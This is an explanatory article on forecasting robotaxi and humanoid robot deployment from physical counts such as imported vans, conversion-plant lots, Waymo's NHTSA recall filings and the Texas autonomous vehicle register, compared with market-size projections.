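# Forecasting robotaxi and humanoid robot deployment from factory, component and fleet counts

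## Robotaxis, humanoid robots and two ways to forecast them

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver and runs as part of a fleet. Passengers order one through an app, as with Uber. A humanoid robot is a general-purpose robot with a roughly human body plan, usually two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. Both are forms of embodied AI, which means AI that acts in the world through a machine, unlike a chatbot, which outputs text. TechNode (2026) noted that the research firm Omdia published its humanoid figures in a report on "embodied robotics". Robotaxi software turns signals from cameras, lasers and radar into steering, braking and acceleration, and humanoid software turns camera images and instructions into joint movements.

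A software company can give a new chatbot to millions of people in a day, but somebody has to build, ship and store each additional robotaxi or humanoid, and outsiders can often see them along the way. Forecasters can therefore start by counting physical objects, such as vehicles on a factory lot, sensors a supplier has delivered or cars a company has added to its fleet. Most published forecasts instead start from company announcements or from market-size projections, which are estimates of future sales or units that analysts usually build from assumed demand, price and rate of adoption.

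### Who makes and runs them

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi fleet, with about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Waymo is also first in the ranking Axios published in *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026), followed by three Chinese operators, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, and then Tesla. Autnmy AI, which produced the ranking, gives 70% of the weight to driverless operations, scale and revenue, so promises count for little. Uber has no self-driving system of its own and sells rides in other companies' robotaxis.

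Chinese firms dominate humanoids even more. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, attributed about three quarters of the roughly 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 to two of them, AgiBot and Unitree. Galbot, UBTech and Leju were next. The best-known American makers are Tesla, which makes Optimus, and Figure AI. Fortune (2026), citing Omdia figures, reported that each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025.

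### From a factory in Ningbo to a paid ride

Waymo's newest vehicle, an electric van named the Ojai, passes through most of the stages that matter for a forecast. It starts as a base vehicle, the car or van as its maker delivers it, before anyone fits self-driving hardware. Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, builds the platform, body, battery and motors in Ningbo. InsideEVs explained in *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time* that Zeekr leaves out Chinese-made connectivity equipment, which US rules restrict.

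The vans enter the United States through the port of Los Angeles, at a tariff reported as either 102.5% or 127.5%. Records of each shipment give outsiders their first count. Waymo had imported more than 3,200 vans by August 2026, according to the trade news service AutoTechInsight (2026), citing Forbes.

The base vehicle then goes to a plant in Mesa, Arizona, which Waymo runs with the contract manufacturer Magna. Workers there fit it with the sensors, computers and wiring it needs to drive itself, a step called vehicle conversion or retrofitting. In 2025, when the plant was still working on the company's earlier car, the Jaguar I-PACE, a Waymo spokesman told Automotive Dive that workers first build the components into sub-assemblies and then install those in the vehicle. An Ojai receives 13 cameras, four lidars (laser range-finders) and six radars. A plant's conversion throughput is the number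 of vehicles it finishes converting in a given period. Nobody outside the company sees that number directly, but a Reddit user counts the converted and unconverted vans on the Mesa lot each month, and EVwire has relayed the results.

After conversion, Waymo staff drive the car by hand to check hardware and software, and then commission it for service. This takes little time per car, but approving a new model takes much longer. In a February post on the sixth generation of its driving system, Waymo (2026) announced that the Ojai van would begin carrying employees and their guests with nobody at the wheel. On 28 May it invited selected members of the public in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles to ride for free. It opened the van to all riders in those cities on 19 August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 described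 the August step as the change from free trial to commercial service (*美国人可以坐上中国电动车了！极氪制造 还是无人驾驶*, 2026). A van that left the Mesa line in March was therefore complete about five months before it could carry paying riders.

Some vehicles are also listed in a public register. Texas keeps a database of robotaxis, which listed 69 Teslas in June 2026, up from 42 two weeks before, according to Axios. The registered fleet is all the vehicles officially registered as driverless, whether or not they carry anyone, while the fleet in service is only those that carry paying passengers. A company can register a car and leave it parked, so the registered fleet may be larger than the fleet in service.

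A robotaxi's last stop before entering service is the depot, where the operator keeps its cars between shifts. In *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, the blogger Herger (2026) counted about 98 Jaguars and 102 Ojais at one depot. According to Waymo's 2025 company post *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing*, a car for the Phoenix fleet drives itself out of the plant and can pick up its first passenger in under 30 minutes, while a car for another city can start within hours of reaching its depot.

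Lead time is the delay between a physical step, such as conversion, and entry into service. Waymo's half hour is a best case for a model already in commercial use, and it excludes any time a van spends waiting on the lot. The lead time for the first Ojais was months long. Forecasting a fleet from a factory count requires deciding which of these delays applies.

### From motors to a working humanoid

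The chain for a humanoid is shorter and gives an outsider fewer places to look for signs of production. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) divides a humanoid, such as Unitree's main product, the G1, into a structural skeleton, actuators (the motor units that move the joints), hands, sensors, computing hardware and a battery system. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported that Unitree makes its own motors, sensors and reducers, which are gear sets that trade a motor's speed for force. This helps keep the robot cheap, but it also means that an outsider who watched only independent parts suppliers would miss much of Unitree's production.

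Unitree ships each G1 after assembly and testing, and research firms count the shipment. Many G1s go to universities and laboratories. There is little public data on how much the robots are used after that, because humanoids have no equivalent of a robotaxi's paid ride. Shipment totals are a fair measure of sales but a poor measure of labour, because they count a robot that works every shift the same as one left in storage. Some humanoids do work in industry. AgiBot, for example, has placed groups of its G2 on production lines for consumer electronics and car components. But Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment and performance, or to research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%.

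### Two meanings of conversion

News reports also use "conversion" for a process that has little in common with the first. A line conversion refits a car production line to make robotaxis or robots. Tesla did this at its plant in Fremont, California. The last Model S and Model X left the line on 9 May 2026, and Tesla set a target of one million Optimus robots a year for the same space, according to EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026). Tesla said it took the old line apart in 46 days, according to Dnistran's *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory To Build Robots*.

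Converting a vehicle produces one more robotaxi, whereas converting a production line produces only an empty line and an estimate of what it could make. That estimate is the nameplate capacity, the output a factory is said to be able to reach, and actual output can fall far below it. The old line at Fremont could make 100,000 cars a year, but Tesla had lately been selling about 30,000 a year of the two models made on it, as Digital Today noted. The "tens of thousands" of vehicles a year that Waymo says Mesa will be able to build is also a nameplate capacity.

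Some robotaxis, such as Tesla's Cybercab and the vehicle from the American operator Zoox, are purpose-built and need no conversion because the self-driving system is installed on the production line. Pony.ai is moving toward this approach. Its seventh-generation car needs a little work after leaving the line, and the company plans to build the eighth entirely on the line from mid-2027, according to Counterpoint Research's *Robotaxis Have Proved They Can Drive. Can They Scale?* (2026). These vehicles don't sit half-finished in a lot awaiting conversion, so a forecaster has to count them as they come off the line.

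### How analysts build a market-size projection

An analyst who makes a market-size projection begins with potential demand: all the taxi rides people buy, say, or all the wages employers pay for work a robot might do. The next step is to assume what share the new product will capture by some year. A price, or a yearly revenue per machine, then connects money to units:

```
revenue  = potential demand × share captured
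machines = revenue ÷ revenue per machine
```

When about 1,500 robotaxis were operating commercially in the United States, Goldman Sachs projected about 35,000 in 2030, with $7 billion in annual revenue and roughly 8% of the US rideshare market. Those figures imply a total market of about $88 billion and yearly revenue of $200,000 per car. If the assumed share were halved, the projected fleet would halve too. The projection is equally sensitive to revenue per car, which varies a great deal between forecasts. Counterpoint Research expects 3.6 million robotaxis worldwide and $168 billion of services revenue by 2035, or under $50,000 per vehicle. The years and countries differ, so neither figure refutes the other, but a reader who sees only the headline number can't tell which assumption it depends on most.

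Analysts vary the method. Some express adoption as a share of car sales. S&P Global (2025), for example, forecast that 375,000 autonomous vehicles would be sold in mainland China in 2035, about 1.3% of the light-vehicle market there. Others apply an annual growth rate to today's market. *Robotaxi Market Size Poised for Explosive 91.8% Growth*, a marketing page for MarketsandMarkets' own report, uses this approach to project growth from $400 million to $45.7 billion by 2030. Compounding makes the result very sensitive to the assumed growth rate. Over seven years, growth of 91.8% a year multiplies a market about 95 times, while growth of 60% a year, which would still be extraordinary, multiplies it about 27 times.

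The potential demand for humanoids is human labour. Morgan Stanley assessed how far humanoids could do the work in 831 job classifications and projected 40,000 units in the United States by 2030, 8 million by 2040 and 63 million by 2050. It valued the 2050 figure at about $3 trillion in salaries, or nearly $48,000 per robot per year. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* also projected a global market of $5 trillion in 2050, with more than a billion robots in use. By May 2026 the bank had raised the value to $7.5 trillion but still projected a billion robots, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026), so the extra $2.5 trillion did not come from a larger robot population.

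### How a forecast from physical counts works

The other method starts from a count of machines that already exist at an earlier stage of the chain. The forecaster adds the lead time to the date of the count and subtracts the units that will drop out along the way. Such a count is a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the quantity being forecast and so helps predict it.

Waymo's position in late 2026 is a rough example. It had about 3,700 Jaguars in August, a number that cannot grow much because Jaguar stopped making the car in December 2024. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that it planned to have imported a total of 5,100 Zeekr vans by the end of the year. That would make 8,800 vehicles, plus a few Hyundais, and Waymo could hardly run more than that in the first weeks of 2027, however many people want rides. Its reported goal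 of 8,000 by the end of 2026 is below this ceiling, but meeting it would require more than four in five of the vans to be in service by then. This arithmetic is no help in judging its goal of 20,000 by the end of 2027, since most of those vehicles have yet to reach the country. The ceiling also depends partly on a plan, since only about 3,200 of the vans had landed by August.

Whether the fleet reaches its ceiling also depends on the binding constraint, the slowest stage in the chain. If that stage is the Mesa plant, the number of vans leaving it will track the fleet closely. If a later stage is slower, converted vans will pile up. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, pointed out that Waymo also needs teleoperators, the staff who assist cars remotely. In London, Uber and the British firm Wayve had approval for supervised robotaxis, but driverless service had to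 wait for operating guidance from the city's transport authority, a delay that factory counts would not have shown.

Market-size projections and physical counts suit different questions. A market-size projection estimates how large a business could become if people adopt it at a given rate, usually by 2030, 2035 or 2050. A count of factories, components and fleets estimates how many machines can be running soon. It is informative for some months, or perhaps a year or two if it includes firm orders. Beyond that, the forecaster has to rely on nameplate capacities and company targets, and counting loses most of its advantage. A fair comparison therefore needs a target that both methods can forecast, such as the number of robotaxis in service at the end of a particular year. It should also include a trend forecast, which only extends the recent growth of the series, because a method that can't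 beat it isn't worth the extra effort.

The two methods can be compared by how close their forecasts came to the number of machines that later existed, at each forecast horizon. If physical counts did better, it also matters whether the useful ones were imported base vehicles, converted vans, parts, registrations or additions to the fleet. Robotaxis have a record of about ten years for testing this. Humanoids have shipped in volume only since 2025, so the evidence for them is much thinner.

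## How a factory count becomes a fleet forecast

Every forecast from physical counts uses the same bookkeeping:

```
future fleet = present fleet
             + vehicles entering service during the lead time
             − vehicles retired
```

Economists have long applied this equation to ordinary cars. *Motor Vehicle Stocks, Scrappage, and Sales* (Greenspan and Cohen, 1996) sets new vehicle sales equal to the change in the number of vehicles on the road plus the number scrapped, and forecasts sales from estimates of those two quantities. A robotaxi forecaster solves the same equation for the size of the fleet. The number of vehicles entering service is partly known, because some of them are already built and parked on a lot. The equation is true by definition, so any error in the forecast comes from its inputs.

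### Observing each term

The size of the current fleet should be easy to find. Operators occasionally publish round figures, and the Texas register became public on 28 May 2026, when Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026) reported 42 Teslas and 577 Waymos. By 19 November the register listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

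The registered fleet can be much larger than the fleet in service. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, reported that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 cars. The log misses any car that no contributor has come across, so the number on the road was probably between 518 and 1,107. A stricter test is to count only the cars active in the past week. On 22 September Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, did this and found 8.

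A forecaster who starts from the registered fleet and then adds the vehicles waiting to enter service will count some cars twice, because a parked car may already be registered. Starting from the fleet in service avoids this.

Vehicles pass through the plant before entering service, and outsiders can work out its output by subtraction. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 vans arrive by ship in a month and the number of unconverted vans on the plant's lot rises by 40. If every arriving van goes to that lot, workers must have converted about 160. If the number of converted vans on the lot rises by 60 in the same month, about 100 have left for depots.

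Entries also appear afterwards in a register, but in batches. Tesla had 573 registered Cybercabs from late October until 17 November, when it added 200 in one afternoon. By the end of the month it had 1,107. A forecaster would have predicted no growth from the flat weeks and 6,000 new registrations a month from that afternoon. The average over the whole period, about 530 in a month, is the only one of these rates worth using, though it covers only one month.

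Retirements are the hardest term to observe. Greenspan and Cohen found that American registration data overstated the number of cars in use, because a scrapped car stayed registered until its owner failed to renew. A car registered on 1 May 1991 and wrecked the next day was still counted in July 1991 and left the statistics only in July 1992. A robotaxi register could overstate the fleet in the same way if operators are slow to remove retired vehicles.

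For private cars the error is small at first, because very few leave the road in their first three years. The two economists allowed for a loss of only 1% in the first year, and half of the cars from the late 1970s were still on the road after 13 years. Robotaxis will probably not last as long, because they cover far more miles in a year and an operator may withdraw a whole model once its sensors or computers are out of date. Counting cars at a depot isn't enough to work out how many have been retired. When Herger first counted more Ojais than Jaguars at a San Francisco depot, Waymo might have been retiring Jaguars, moving them elsewhere or adding Ojais.

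### The slowest stage sets the pace

A vehicle needs several things before it can carry passengers, and the scarcest of them limits the rate at which the fleet can grow:

```
entries per month ≤ the smallest of:
    base vehicles delivered
    vehicles converted
    vehicles for which there are parts
    depot spaces opened or freed
    vehicles that regulators and the software allow
```

A hypothetical operator receives 300 base vehicles each month, has parts for 280, can convert 220, opens depot spaces for 120 and has permission for 400. At most 120 vehicles a month can enter service, so 100 converted vehicles pile up each month. If the plant doubled its capacity, the parts supply would limit conversions to 280 a month. Still only 120 vehicles would enter service, and 160 would pile up. A forecaster who counted conversions would see output rise by more than a quarter and wrongly expect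 the fleet to grow faster.

Hospitals have the same problem. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) describes emergency departments where nurses are scarce and managers respond by adding doctors. Patients wait for nurses while the extra doctors stand idle. The number of doctors on shift is then a poor predictor of how many patients are treated, though it would be a good one if doctors were scarce. Similarly, a count of vehicles or parts forecasts the fleet well only if it measures the slowest stage.

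The rule limits a sustained rate, and a company with vehicles in stock can exceed it for a while. A thousand converted vans on a lot could fill a new depot within days, regardless of that week's production. Tesla's record of 285 Cybercabs registered on 26 November presumably reflects how many it had in stock, and is weak evidence of how many it builds in a day.

Port records and lot counts cover the first two of these limits, but checking depot space takes a visit, and the time of the visit matters. In *Waymo Depot in Sunnyvale* (Herger, 2026), the blogger judged that there was plenty of room for more cars, but he recorded it at 3:30 on a weekday afternoon, when many of the cars would have been out working. A count in the middle of the night would be a better test.

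Permission is harder to count because it tends to come all at once. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and a rule change in July 2026 unblocked such cars, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab car park lap isn't the real story*. Before then, nobody could have used the number of finished Cybercabs to predict how many would carry the public. From July onward, a different step in the chain limited deployment, so a different count became the useful one to watch. Public rides began in Austin in September.

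Regulators can also restrict vehicles already in service. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026) reported that in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after its cars ran into trouble at construction zones on Highway 101. The order removed no cars from the fleet, so it would not change the result of the equation at the start of this section, but each car could now do less. A forecast of rides or revenue would need another term to account for this.

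### Little's law and a worked example

To turn a lot count into a forecast, the forecaster needs to know how long vehicles wait there, and outsiders rarely see any one vehicle both arrive and leave. A theorem from the study of queues supplies the answer. John Little, an operations researcher at MIT, published a general proof in 1961:

```
average stock = flow × average wait
```

Suppose somebody counts the vans on a lot every day for a year and adds up the counts. The total is the number of van-days spent on the lot. Dividing it by the number of days gives the average stock, and dividing it by the number of vans that passed through gives the average wait. The average stock therefore equals the average wait times the number of vans passing through per day, regardless of the order in which they leave.

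*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) describes a chip factory that starts 1,000 silicon wafers a day and has 45,000 in process on average. Without tracking individual wafers, we can calculate that the average wafer takes 45,000 / 1,000 = 45 days to get through the factory.

In a hypothetical example, a robotaxi plant finishes 50 vehicles a week, and the number of finished vehicles waiting on its lot has held steady at 600 for months. The operator has 3,000 vehicles in service and retires 10 a week.

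```
average wait          = 600 ÷ 50             = 12 weeks
entering in 12 weeks  = 50 × 12              = 600
retired in 12 weeks   = 10 × 12              = 120
fleet in 12 weeks     = 3,000 + 600 − 120    = 3,480
```

The fleet will grow by 480 vehicles. Because the number of vehicles on the lot is steady, as many leave each week as arrive, so the plant's output can be used as the number entering service.

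Little described the law as belonging to "the measurement business, not the forecasting business". It measures how long vehicles have waited so far. A forecaster who applies it to the next 12 weeks is also assuming that vehicles will keep leaving at the same rate.

When the stock never falls to zero, Little and Graves say the law also requires that everything entering the system eventually leaves, that the stock is about the same size at the end of the period as at the start, and that the items' average age is not rising or falling. They illustrate the last condition with a shop that keeps 100 dolls in stock and sells two a week, which suggests a wait of 50 weeks. One new doll in ten has a mauve hat, and almost nobody buys those. After five years the shop still has 100 dolls, but about half have mauve hats and are getting older, while the dolls that do sell wait less than 50 weeks.

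The same problem can go unnoticed in a vehicle lot if some of the vans will never leave. Suppose 150 of the 600 are stuck. The others then wait 9 weeks instead of 12. The forecast of 3,480 holds as long as the plant keeps running, because 50 vans still leave each week. But if the plant closes for a refit, the lot can supply only 450 more vehicles, and a forecast that assumed 600 will be 150 too high.

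Little and Graves also suggest avoiding the problem by ignoring the existing stock and following one batch of new items from entry to exit. An observer could note the number plates of newly converted vans and record when each first appears in service. Riders who log individual Cybercabs are already collecting the second half of that information.

### When the lot keeps growing

Now change the example. The plant still finishes 50 vehicles a week, but the lot gains 20 a week. Only 30 a week can be entering service:

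```
entering in 12 weeks  = 30 × 12              = 360
retired in 12 weeks   = 10 × 12              = 120
fleet in 12 weeks     = 3,000 + 360 − 120    = 3,240
```

The fleet grows by 240, half the earlier figure, although the plant's output is unchanged. A step after the plant is now the constraint, so the plant's output overstates the coming fleet. The lead time has changed too. If vans leave the lot in the order they arrived, one finished today waits 20 weeks (600 ÷ 30), and one finished 12 weeks from now, when the lot holds 840, will wait 28.

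Applying Little's law mechanically here gives a misleading answer. Little proved a version that is exact over any finite period, even when the stock grows, as long as the vehicles present at the start count as arrivals. Over these 12 weeks, 1,200 vehicles and an average stock of 720 give an average wait of 7.2 weeks. This correctly measures the waiting inside the 12 weeks but leaves out any waiting before or after, so it can't be used as a lead time.

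The lot can grow simply because the plant has sped up, since more vans are then waiting at any one time. If the invented plant went from 50 to 75 vehicles a week and the wait stayed at 12 weeks, the lot would settle at 900 with nothing blocked. The ratio of the lot to weekly output shows whether vans are blocked. In the plant that sped up, the ratio returns to 12 once the lot has caught up, while in the blocked plant it goes from 12 to 16.8 in 12 weeks and keeps rising.

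An operator may also be holding vehicles for a launch, in which case the lot will empty quickly once service starts. IT之家 reported that a video showed more than 50 Cybercabs in a Dallas parking lot before Tesla's planned start of service there. Only a second count, some weeks after the launch, could show whether the cars were being held for it or had no planned use.

### Why counts look months ahead and projections look years ahead

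Little's law also shows how far ahead a forecaster can rely on a count. In the steady version of the example, suppose there are another 300 unconverted vans at the plant and 200 more at sea. With the 600 on the lot, the pipeline holds 1,100 vehicles, enough for 22 weeks at 50 a week. From the 23rd week on, the forecast depends on plans for vans that are not yet in the pipeline.

The horizon gets shorter as the fleet grows faster, unless the pipeline grows too. If the flow doubled to 100 vehicles a week, the same 1,100 vehicles would last only 11 weeks.

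A market-size projection has no such limit, because it isn't based on a count of machines. Greenspan and Cohen made one as part of their forecast, multiplying the number of American households by the share that owned a car and by the average number of cars per owning household. They considered the method strong because its result depends on a few factors that are easy to forecast. The number of households was growing by about 1.25 million a year, and the pattern of car ownership had barely changed in a decade.

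A robotaxi projection also multiplies potential demand by a share, but the current share is close to zero, so there is no settled ratio to carry forward and the analyst has to assume one. This is a weakness whatever year is forecast. The method still makes more sense for 2035 than for next spring, because nine years is long enough to build plants and depots and obtain permits, and the main limit may then be what people will pay for. Next spring's fleet is limited by vehicles and permits, and a 2035 projection gives a figure for it only if somebody draws a curve between the two dates.

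There should therefore be some horizon at which the projection overtakes the count, though the theory doesn't fix where it is.

### Plants that nobody has built yet

A critic could accept all of this and still object that counting would give much the same forecast for an industry about to stall as for one about to grow a hundredfold, when most people want a forecast to tell the two apart. If robotaxis become common, most of those running in the 2030s will come from production lines that do not exist today, and counting vans in Arizona reveals nothing about those lines.

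Factories themselves take years to build. A company has to apply for permits, pour concrete and order machinery long before the first car comes out, and outsiders can often see this happening. Tesla announced on 16 November 2026 that it would spend €3 billion on its plant at Grünheide, near Berlin, mostly to make Cybercabs. Potter reported in *Tesla Bets $3.3 Billion On Cybercab Production At Giga Berlin* that the new building would be roughly twice the size of the existing main hall and that a permit application was due before the end of the year. Construction should begin in the first half of 2027 and production in 2029, according to The Brussels Times' *Tesla to invest billions in its German plant* (2026). A forecaster who tracks the permit and then the building work can look more than two years ahead, several times further than the 22 weeks in the example.

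The extra distance makes the forecast less reliable, partly because the dates can slip. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tesla to invest 3 bln euros to expand German factory* reported that the first Grünheide plant opened in 2022 after two tumultuous years of approval and construction, and that some residents and activists oppose the expansion. The building's eventual capacity of a million Cybercabs a year is also a nameplate figure and Tesla's own long-term target. At that rate, a six-month delay would mean 500,000 fewer cars, more than a hundred times the size of Waymo's whole fleet in late 2026. Tesla could also use the building for another model if Cybercab demand disappointed.

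These doubts shrink as the company spends more on the factory. A permit application costs little and is easy to abandon, while installed machinery is expensive and often specific to one vehicle model. But by the time the machinery is installed, much of the forecast's extra lead time is gone.

The lack of a new building site doesn't rule out a production increase, because a company can reuse a plant it already has. IT之家 reported that Tesla plans to wind down the Cybertruck at its Texas factory by late summer 2027 to make room for Cybercabs. Operators that convert ordinary vehicles may need only a larger conversion plant, because their base vehicles can come from existing car factories. Their expansion could come with much less than two years' warning.

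## How many robotaxis there are

Scoring a forecast requires knowing the actual fleet size on the target date. Waymo publishes only round figures, so the most precise public record of its fleet comes from its safety recalls.

### Waymo's fleet in its recall filings

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, along with the number of vehicles that may have it. Waymo usually fixes defects remotely, by updating the cars' software or restricting where they may drive, and files the recall paperwork weeks or months later. Because the cars share their software, a defect usually affects all of them, and the number reported is then the size of the fleet.

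Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because some had hit chains and gates, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo counted them from its records of each vehicle's software and whether the vehicle could drive without a person. The count therefore excludes vans awaiting conversion and cars that staff still drive by hand. It also includes driverless cars that are under repair or carry only employees, so the fleet in service is somewhat smaller.

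Waymo filed that report on 12 May 2025, but the defect existed only in software older than the 7 November 2024 release, which the last car received on 26 December. The 1,212 cars are therefore the fleet of late 2024. The table below dates each figure by when the vehicles it covers were in the fleet. The Jaguars use the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system and the Ojai vans use the sixth.

| Vehicles | Fleet as of | Filed | Generation | Net additions per month since the last comparable count |
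|---|---|---|---|---|
| 444 | January 2024 | February 2024 | fifth | |
| 672 | about June 2024 | June 2024 | fifth | about 45 |
| 1,212 | November 2024 | 12 May 2025 | fifth | about 110 |
| 3,067 | 5 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | fifth | about 155 |
| 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | 6 May 2026 | fifth and sixth | about 130 |
| 3,871 | 19 May 2026 | 17 June 2026 | fifth, freeway-capable only | not comparable |
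| 4,488 | 6 to 19 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | fifth and sixth | about 100 |

The two oldest figures, 444 and 672, are the weakest. *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, Kalia and colleagues) reported that all 444 cars had received new software the month before, but not whether they were the whole fleet. The 672 figure comes from a recall after a Waymo hit a utility pole in Phoenix, and the table dates it only by the month of filing.

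The next two counts are firmer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that drove past stopped school buses, a fault that Waymo introduced in an August 2025 software release and fixed in another that November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads and has the most precise date of all, because Waymo restricted every affected vehicle on 20 April 2026.

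The 3,791 in the flood filing is the number of cars in Waymo's fleet at the time, not the total it had ever equipped. The production dates run back to March 2022, but Waymo stated that all the affected vehicles had received the interim fix, which scrapped cars could not have received. The same holds for the 1,212 and the 3,067, so the differences between these figures are additions minus retirements.

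### Two figures that look alike and one that conflicts

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles, 80 more than the 3,791 in the filing a month earlier, even though its category is narrower. It concerns freeway construction zones, so it includes only fifth-generation cars that can use freeways without a driver and excludes every Ojai. The fifth-generation fleet must therefore have grown by at least 80 between 20 April and 19 May, and the whole fleet probably grew by more.

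The same number appeared again in November, when Waymo filed two recalls on one day, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for police officers directing traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in an online log of cases, repeats a press report that the recalls covered 3,871 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, used the recall documents and gave 4,488, counting both hardware generations. So did Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

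The higher figure is almost certainly right, because a November recall of both generations is unlikely to have covered exactly as many vehicles as a June recall of one. A reporter more likely copied the lower number from the earlier freeway recall, which has a similar subject. The 4,488 figure still comes from press accounts, and its cut-off date is less exact than April's. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo finished the traffic-control fix on 6 November and filed both recalls on 19 November, so the count dates from between those two days.

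The same article mentions a federal inquiry into the school bus problem that covers "nearly 3,000" Waymo vehicles. That number doesn't indicate the size of the fleet in November 2026.

### How fast the fleet has grown

The monthly additions follow from the counts and the time between them:

```
Nov 2024 to Nov 2025:  (3,067 − 1,212) ÷ 11.9 months        ≈ 155 a month
Nov 2025 to Apr 2026:  (3,791 − 3,067) ÷ 5.5 months         ≈ 130 a month
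Apr 2026 to Nov 2026:  (4,488 − 3,791) ÷ 6.6 to 7.0 months  ≈ 100 to 106 a month
```

Waymo's fleet is more than three times as large as it was at the end of 2024, but it has been adding fewer cars a month. Its monthly growth rate has fallen more steeply, from about 8% to 4% and then to about 2.5%.

Some of the slowdown may come from retirements. Waymo had 3,871 freeway-capable Jaguars in May and, according to press figures, about 3,700 Jaguars in August. If it withdrew 170 of them, it must have added roughly 870 vehicles between April and November, or about 125 to 130 a month, to produce a net gain of 697. The August figure is round, so rounding could also explain the difference. Either way, a fleet forecast has to match net additions.

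Dating the counts by the day Waymo filed them would instead show additions of about 50 a month until May 2025, about 265 a month for the rest of that year, and then 150 and 108. Most of that pattern comes from the six months Waymo took to file the 1,212, but a forecaster might look for a factory problem to explain the drop.

Forecasts usually have year-end targets, but none of the counts falls on 31 December, so scoring the forecasts requires some interpolation. Eight weeks of growth after 5 November bring the 2025 fleet to about 3,300, and starting from 17 November, when the last car received the school bus fix, gives nearly the same answer. The end of 2024 is less certain. If the 1,212 are the cars that existed on 7 November, the fleet had perhaps 1,490 by the new year. If Waymo also counted cars that it commissioned with the old software while the update was still spreading, the figure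 is nearer 1,240. It would be unfair to penalise a forecast for that date for an error of a couple of hundred cars.

### What the Texas register counts

Recall filings appear only when something goes wrong, and they cover only one large operator well. The Texas register covers every company subject to the state's authorization requirement, which was created by Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' (TxDMV) *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), companies have needed an active authorization since 28 May 2026, and the public can look them up online on any day.

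TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* defines an automated vehicle as one capable of Level 4 or Level 5 automation. A Level 4 car drives itself within set limits, such as one city in fair weather, and needs no person ready to take over. A Level 5 car has no such limits. A company needs the authorization to carry passengers or goods commercially in these vehicles on Texas roads without a human driver. Private owners who use such a car for themselves don't need it. Since the rule covers goods as well as passengers, self-driving trucks belong on the register too, and its total would overstate the number of robotaxis.

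Once TxDMV approves a company's application, the company adds and deletes vehicles itself, pays no fee, and keeps an authorization that never expires. Companies can therefore easily list a car early and have little reason to remove one promptly, so the count will tend to be too high.

The count can also be too low, though by less. TxDMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) normally allows 30 days to report a change, so a new car may be missing for up to a month. The department named adding a vehicle as a reportable change only after the City of Austin asked whether it counted.

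Austin also asked for companies to report fleet sizes and local counts to cities. TxDMV answered that this was outside its authority, so nobody can tell from the register whether a car is in Austin, Dallas or Houston. When the city asked whether a company that had not yet launched needed an authorization before testing and mapping, TxDMV replied that it depends on the facts. Quartz (2026) described the law as covering companies that test or deploy autonomous vehicles, which is broader than the state's own wording, and some test cars may well be on the register.

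### Waymo, Tesla and Avride in Texas

These are the totals published since the register opened. A dash means the report for that date had no figure for the company.

| Date in 2026 | Waymo | Tesla | Avride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 577 | 42 | 317 |
| mid-June | – | 69 | – |
| 1 September | – | about 314 | – |
| 10 November | 1,297 | 1,302 | – |
| 17 November, morning | 1,321 | 1,306 | – |
| 17 November, evening | 1,321 | 1,507 | – |

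Avride, which develops self-driving cars and works with Uber, had more than seven times as many vehicles on the first list as Tesla. Quartz also reported 47 vehicles for Nuro and 35 for Zoox. The later reports in the table focused on the competition between Tesla and Waymo, so the table has only one count for Avride, which is not enough to show a trend.

On 1 September, Tesla had 269 Model Ys and 45 Cybercabs, according to *特斯拉将Cybercab纳入Robotaxi运营体系，登记45辆* (2026) by the Chinese car news account 车圈内参. The Cybercab appeared on the list for the first time that day, three days before Tesla's launch event for it. By 10 November, Tesla had 729 Model Ys and 573 Cybercabs, and its total passed Waymo's for the first time, by five vehicles, according to the count relayed in AutoSpies' *Tesla Overtakes Waymo In Texas Robotaxi Fleet Size* (2026).

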